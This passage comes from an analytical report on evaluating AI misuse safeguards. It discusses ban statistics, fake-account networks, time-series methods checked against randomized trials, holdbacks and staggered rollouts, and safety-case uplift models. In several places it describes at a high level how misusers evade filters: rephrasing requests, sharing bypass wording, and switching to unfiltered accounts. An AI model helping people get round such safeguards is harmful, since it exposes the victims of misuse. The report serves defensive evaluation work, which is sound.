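| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Misuse may have grown in 2026, but the number of bans would also rise if Claude gained users, if detection improved or if the rules became broader. Anthropic does not publish the number of active accounts, so outsiders can't calculate a ban rate. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. By January, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so someone may now be banned only for using Claude from an unsupported country. The jump in successful appeals suggests that Anthropic also began banning users on weaker evidence, since a lower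 threshold usually catches more innocent users.

One person can also have many accounts banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through networks of fake accounts and replace each account that gets banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts. In 2026 Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). If each ban leads to a new account and another ban, stricter enforcement can multiply the number of banned accounts even if the number of misusers doesn't increase.

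A fall in bans is just as ambiguous. Bans dropped by more than a third in early 2025, which could mean that a safeguard had discouraged misuse, that detection had become weaker, or that misusers had moved to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use several AI models in one operation, so some of them could move easily.

Enforcement can also cost a company revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). How strictly a company enforces its rules may therefore vary for reasons unrelated to misuse.

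Counts of child-safety reports have similar problems. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, 69 percent more than a year earlier. OpenAI warns in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which accompanies a different set of moderation counts, that changes to products, policies or measurement methods can move the figures. Anthropic's child-safety count rose from 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second, when Anthropic began to mention classifiers as well as matching against known images. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic gives 15,079 reports rather than a number of pieces of content. Matching produced 84 percent of these reports, so the classifiers can't directly explain most of the latest figure. Because matching finds known images that users upload, a safeguard that stopped Claude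 from writing abusive text would leave this count almost unchanged.

A share can also mislead, because it can rise when the number of risky accounts doesn't. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to March 2026 to 56 percent in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but concede that better detection may have contributed. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it can't show how the total number changed. The share would also have risen if safeguards had driven away only low-risk users. If 33 of every 100 accounts are riskier, losing 41 of the low-risk ones raises the share to 56 percent.

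Developers could make their ban counts far more informative by applying the replay method to detection. They would run their current detection system and rules on a stored sample of last year's accounts and count how many would be banned. Suppose Anthropic's current system would ban four times as many of the late-2025 accounts as the old one did. Detection and rule changes would then account for a fourfold rise. Growth in users, changes in their behaviour and banned people coming back would account for the remaining increase, which would be about twofold instead of eightfold.

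## Checks against randomized trials, and designs that create a comparison group

Researchers who have run a randomized trial can discard its control group, estimate the effect again from the remaining data, and compare the result with the trial's estimate. Several teams have done this, and their new estimates range from close to the trial's to several times too large.

### Health trials without their control groups

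The most favourable evidence for ITS comes from health care. In *Evaluating health system interventions*, Fretheim (2025) recalls first trying it on a Norwegian trial of a programme to improve doctors' prescribing. ITS gave an effect of 12 percent and the trial 9 percent. In *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) then made nine such comparisons with data from eight trials, and the 95 percent confidence intervals of the different analyses overlapped in eight of the nine.

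Overlap between intervals is a lenient test of agreement. One trial examined whether special chest pain units in British hospitals reduced admissions. The trial analysis gave a rise of 1.5 percentage points (interval from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 5.8), and ITS gave a fall of 5.2 points (interval from a fall of 1.3 to a fall of 9.0). These results count as agreeing because the intervals overlap, although a hospital manager would draw opposite conclusions from them. Fretheim and colleagues think the ITS may be the better guide, because admissions had been rising in one group and falling in the other before the units opened, and the standard trial analysis ignored those trends.

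The clearest failure was a trial of short educational messages to doctors about diabetes. The share of patients who met a blood sugar target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. An ITS analysis would have attributed the change to the messages, but the decline also stopped among patients whose doctors never received any. Nobody found out why, and Fretheim and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to predict when an ITS will need a control group.

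The sample is also small and selected. Of 89 trials that looked usable, the researchers obtained data from 19 and could use eight. Only four of these had at least six time points on each side of the start date, the minimum Fretheim and colleagues consider reliable.

Adding a comparison series seems to help. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* pools 12 checks of the design, ten of them against randomized experiments, and reports an average bias between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. That is very small, though larger errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

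A single series did much worse in Oregon, which in 2008 used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) found that an ITS would have produced large, statistically significant effects of the wrong sign. One possible reason is that people look for insurance when they are ill, so their need for care may already be returning to normal when coverage starts.

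### Facebook's advertising experiments

The largest check tests a different method. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook. They ignored the control groups and compared users who saw an advertisement with eligible users who happened not to see it, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. One adjustment, matching, compares users with a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, also predicts how likely each user is to respond.

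| Median increase caused by the advertisement | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in three quarters of 1,673 comparisons. In each auction, Facebook's system chooses whom to show an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, and the stored data don't include enough about the auctions to correct for this selection. Gordon and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the data rather than the models.

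### Which check is closest to safeguard data

The advertising result is a reason not to compare users whom a filter blocked with users whom it did not. A filter selects people for what they are trying to do even more directly than an advertising system does, and adjusting for account characteristics is unlikely to remove that difference. But ITS follows the whole user base and doesn't compare those two groups, so we can infer little about it from the failure of the Facebook methods.

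The health trials are much closer in form to a simultaneous deployment, since they have a series of counts, a start date and a change for everyone in the group. But their effects are easier to estimate. The researchers planned the start dates in advance, so a clinic did not usually enter a trial because it had just had an unusually bad month. Patients with diabetes also don't try to get around the intervention, as people misusing an AI may do by rephrasing their requests, and a new alert in the records system rarely changes how a laboratory counts results. The good agreement is therefore probably close to the best that ITS can do for a safeguard. Oregon's applicants may be a better guide where a developer acts on a spike, as xAI did with Grok.

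The six online experiments in *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* show how quickly a good match can become unreliable. In one experiment, the true effect was 0.17, but the method estimated 0.31 using recent data and 0.42 using data three months old. With the older data, it also found a significant effect in the control group, where there was none. Correcting for bias brought the two estimates to 0.20 and 0.16, which is encouraging, but the method needs many untreated units to predict from.

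### A trial whose control group changed

A randomized trial can still leave questions unanswered. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook users a reverse chronological feed, while a control group kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the control group, which suggested that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

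Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group did not have the usual algorithm. Guess and colleagues did not report the 63 emergency changes that Meta made to the ranking around the election. In a separate dataset of news links, the share of views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24 percent lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021.

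If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59, which is the headline reduction of 41 percent. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, a reduction of only 22 percent. But the changes seem to have applied on only about 51 of the 91 days. On that assumption, a rough calculation suggests that the ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

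The correction is shaky because the 24 percent figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the election happened at the same time. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation may have inflated that figure. Their definition of untrustworthy content also differs from the one used in the experiment.

Guess and colleagues had cautioned that results might differ under another ranking system. Their randomized comparison remains valid for the two feeds as they ran in those weeks, and the dispute is over whether it applies to other times. Who controls the product also matters. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works, though Guess and colleagues state that Meta had no right to approve the study before publication.

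A developer could mislead itself in the same way by testing a filter while its moderators are working under emergency measures. The filter would seem to add little because the moderators would catch much of what it would have stopped. The developer should repeat the test when conditions return to normal.

### Releasing the safeguard in random order

The simplest way to get a comparison group is to launch in stages and randomize the order. In *Feasibility and impact of implementing a private care system's diabetes quality improvement*, six of 11 clinics near Portland, Oregon, chosen at random, started a new programme in June 2011, and the other five started a year later. Software makes this easier. In *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*, the New York hospital system NYU Langone switched on a prescribing tool for a random half of its practice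 groups, the smallest units for which it could change the setting. An AI developer could similarly randomize countries, or business customers whose staff share an account.

Staged release identifies the average effect while some groups are still waiting for the safeguard. Once every group has it, the developer must again forecast what misuse would have been without it. With few groups, it is also hard to rule out chance. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of six countries get the safeguard first, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value in a randomization test is 0.05.

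Misusers who switch to unfiltered accounts bias the comparison. Suppose each half of the users would produce 500 cases of abuse without the filter. In the filtered half, 200 cases stop, 200 continue, and misusers move 100 to accounts in the other half. The developer sees 200 cases against 600 and concludes that the filter removes two thirds of abuse. After a full launch, the misusers who switched would have no unfiltered accounts to use. If they gave up, the filter would remove 60 percent of abuse. If they found another way to continue on the service, it would remove 40 percent.

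The developer can measure this movement by varying the share of filtered accounts from country to country. If unfiltered accounts produce more abuse in countries where 90 percent of accounts have the filter than in countries where 50 percent do, misusers are probably moving. Assigning the filter to whole countries reduces this movement among ordinary users, but not among those who disguise their location.

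Misusers in the first countries to get the filter may find wording that gets past it and post that wording online, where misusers in other countries can learn it before the filter reaches them. If so, the filter's effect in the first wave will overstate its effect in later waves. With three waves, the developer can compare the filter's effect during its first month in the first wave with its effect during its first month in the second, using the third wave as the comparison group. If the countries are otherwise similar, a smaller effect in the second wave would suggest that methods had spread.

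### A short holdback

In a holdback, the developer launches the safeguard for nearly everyone but withholds it from a small random group for a few weeks. This identifies the safeguard's effect on misuse from those accounts when almost everyone else has it.

The hypothetical developer described earlier expected 1,055 recorded cases a week without its filter and had 700 with it. Suppose it had left the filter off for 1 percent of accounts for four weeks. If its estimate was right, those accounts would produce about 42 cases. If the filter did nothing, they would have the same rate as everyone else and produce about 28. In that case, chance alone would produce 42 or more cases less than once in a hundred times. This calculation assumes that cases are independent, but one busy misuser can produce dozens, so counting misusing accounts would be safer.

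The filter should keep scoring requests from the held-back accounts without blocking them. Otherwise the developer would detect abuse differently in the two groups, and the comparison would mix the filter's effect on abuse with the difference in detection.

People with many accounts are the main threat to the validity of a holdback. Someone with 100 accounts has a 63 percent chance of owning at least one in a 1 percent holdback (1 − 0.99^100). If they notice which account still works and send everything through it, the held-back group will show far more misuse than it would if nobody had the filter, and the filter's effect will be overestimated. To limit this bias, the developer can assign accounts in clusters that share a payment card or device, keep the holdback secret and short, and analyse only accounts that existed before it began. Sharing outputs between users causes a similar bias.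 If a held-back user makes harmful images for friends whose own requests fail, the friends stop asking, and the drop in their requests is wrongly credited to the filter.

A longer holdback could show whether the effect lasts, but *Post Launch Evaluation* notes that such groups are expensive to maintain, often too small for precise results, and less reliable over time as other product changes affect them. An alternative is to suspend the safeguard for a new random group some months later. This would measure the filter's remaining effect once misusers have had time to learn its weaknesses, but it would miss the effect on people who left the service at launch and never came back.

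### Switching the filter on and off

A developer can also randomize weeks instead of users, turning the filter on for everybody in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others. With four weeks on and four off, there are 70 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Misusers can't avoid the filter by switching accounts, because every account on the service has the same setting.

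This design identifies the filter's short-run effect if one week's setting does not affect behaviour in the next. Misusers can easily break that condition by waiting for an "off" week. If the invented developer's misusers postponed 100 cases from each "on" week to the following "off" week, the design would compare 700 cases with 1,155 and estimate a reduction of 455 instead of 355. People discouraged by the filter in an "on" week may also stay away during the next "off" week, which would make the filter look less effective. Excluding a few days after each switch from the analysis reduces both errors, but a way around the filter that misusers learn in one "on" week will still work in the next, so the estimate will depend on how late in the experiment it is measured.

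Switching works best for safeguards that take effect immediately and stop having an effect once they are off, such as a block on a single output, and is a poor choice for account bans. Switching a safeguard off also removes the protection for every user at once, which is hard to justify when the harm is serious. An accidental filter outage can serve as an "off" period, but developers would have to check that the cause of the outage, such as a flood of traffic, did not also change the amount of abuse.

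### Randomizing which flagged cases come first

Human reviewers often can't examine every flagged case, so the developer can let chance partly decide who waits. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory for public services such as housing assistance. A lottery assigns each applicant to a queue, and applicants with higher risk scores have better odds of joining the fast queue. Places go to the fast queue first and, within each queue, to whoever has waited longest.

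Comparing similar treated and untreated cases gives the average effect of treatment if their arrival time is unrelated to how they would turn out, given what is known about them. This is unlikely for abuse, because cases are worse and queues are longer during an organized raid, so unreviewed cases would look bad for reasons unrelated to the lack of review. When the condition fails, Lee and colleagues use only the variation that the lottery created. In the simplest version, with two queues and cases of similar risk, the estimate is the difference in later abuse divided by the difference in the probability of review, the same calculation as at Facebook's deletion cut-off.

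Suppose reviewers reach 90 percent of the fast queue and 40 percent of the slow queue. Over the next month, accounts in the fast queue average 0.30 violations and those in the slow queue average 0.40. The estimated effect of review is (0.30 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = −0.20 violations per reviewed account. This estimate applies only to cases whose review depended on their queue. Cases so alarming that they always go first add nothing to it, so the design can't measure the effect of review on the most dangerous cases unless some of them have a small chance of going to the slow queue.

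The division also assumes that the queue matters only through whether a case gets reviewed, not through how long it waits. In moderation the wait matters a great deal, because people keep seeing a threatening post until someone removes it. When the wait matters, the developer should report the undivided difference between the queues, −0.10, as the effect of being placed in the fast queue.

A misuser with several accounts may have some in each queue. If a reviewer who examines one account bans all the others, misuse falls in the slow queue too, and the estimate is too small. If the person moves their activity to an account still waiting in the slow queue, the estimate is too large. Assigning linked accounts to the same queue prevents both errors, to the extent that the developer can link them. When banned users warn others how they were caught, the warnings reach both queues, so the comparison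 does not capture their effect. It also misses anyone whom the existence of review deters from the start, as does the threshold design.

### Is it acceptable to withhold a safeguard?

All the designs that delay protection face the objection that the developer believes the safeguard works and lets some people come to harm in order to prove it. This objection is stronger for misuse than for most product tests because the victims are often not users. A woman whose photograph someone undresses with an image tool has not agreed to its terms of service. Fretheim's list of barriers to randomizing public policies includes informed consent, which researchers can rarely obtain when they assign whole communities, and political resistance to letting a "lottery" decide who benefits. Lee and colleagues argue that passing over those with the greatest need would violate a public service's core mandate, and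 they built their design to avoid doing so.

However, a developer that never tests a safeguard may be giving everyone an ineffective one. That would leave all future victims unprotected and block some users' harmless requests, and the developer would have no reason to look for anything better. Intuition is an unreliable substitute for a test. A decade after the OxyContin reformulation, researchers still disagreed about whether it had prevented deaths or caused them. Companies also withhold safeguards without running an experiment. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company dropped its emergency election measures to protect growth.

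A developer can estimate in advance how much extra misuse a holdback would allow, which for the four-week holdback above is about 14 recorded cases (42 − 28). If these are spam messages, the harm is trivial and refusing to run the holdback would be hard to defend, but no gain in precision justifies allowing 14 more cases of sexual images of children. A developer running the filter silently would also know about each request the developer chose to let through.

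Several of the designs withhold less protection from users than a holdback does. If engineers would have released a filter country by country anyway, randomizing the order adds no delay on average. If reviewers can handle only 1,000 cases a day, choosing cases by lottery changes which ones they see but not how many. For serious harms, a developer can compare two versions of a safeguard so that everyone has some protection, but the comparison measures only the difference between the versions. The developer should set a rule beforehand for stopping early if one group fares much worse.

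Slowness is also a fair argument against trials. Fretheim concedes that the Norwegian trial took so long that its results were less useful by the time they appeared. A three-month test may not be worth running on a safeguard against a method that misusers will abandon within a month.

Outsiders can seldom make these choices. Experiments on a platform's features usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

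### Harms too rare to count

Randomization does not help with harms that have only a handful of incidents a year, because a holdback would contain no cases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its collaborators propose modeling how misuse happens instead of counting incidents. They present this as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the steps for a hypothetical developer.

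First, red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, try to defeat its safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort this takes. Since testing everything together is often impractical, the developer can evaluate the parts separately and combine the results. The developer then puts the estimate into an "uplift model", along with tests of what the AI could help someone do and an analysis of who might try. The model estimates how much the extra effort deters real misusers and how much risk remains. After launch, the developer watches for new ways around the safeguards, for example by paying people who report them. If the estimated risk passes a limit set beforehand, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the deployment.

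The number of people a safeguard stops depends on how long it takes to defeat and how many people would keep trying for that long. Suppose 100 people a year would seek serious help with a weapon, and red-teamers need 40 hours to defeat the safeguard. If only 5 of those people would keep trying for 40 hours, the safeguard stops the other 95. If someone then publishes a method that cuts the effort to one hour, and 60 people would persist that long, the safeguard stops only 40.

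The calculation assumes that the red team's effort is a good guide to how much effort real attackers would need, though they may be less skilled, more patient or able to buy help. It also requires figures for how many people will try and how soon they give up, and there are hardly any data on either. AISI expects the number of attackers and their methods to change during deployment, so the proposal includes continuous monitoring. But monitoring detects a new method only if someone reports it or uses it where the developer can see. A safety case for one assistant also leaves out misuse that moves to other assistants.

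The counterfactual here comes entirely from the model. Missed forecasts can reveal that an ITS is wrong, but years without an incident are compatible with a strong safeguard, a weak one that few people tested, or an attack nobody has traced. A developer could check part of the approach on a more common and less serious kind of misuse, such as fraud. It would use red-team results to predict how much a filter should reduce fraud messages, then measure the reduction with a holdback. If the model were badly wrong about fraudsters' persistence, the developer would have little reason to trust its figures for people seeking weapons. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence about those figures, because someone planning an attack may be willing to work much longer than a fraudster.
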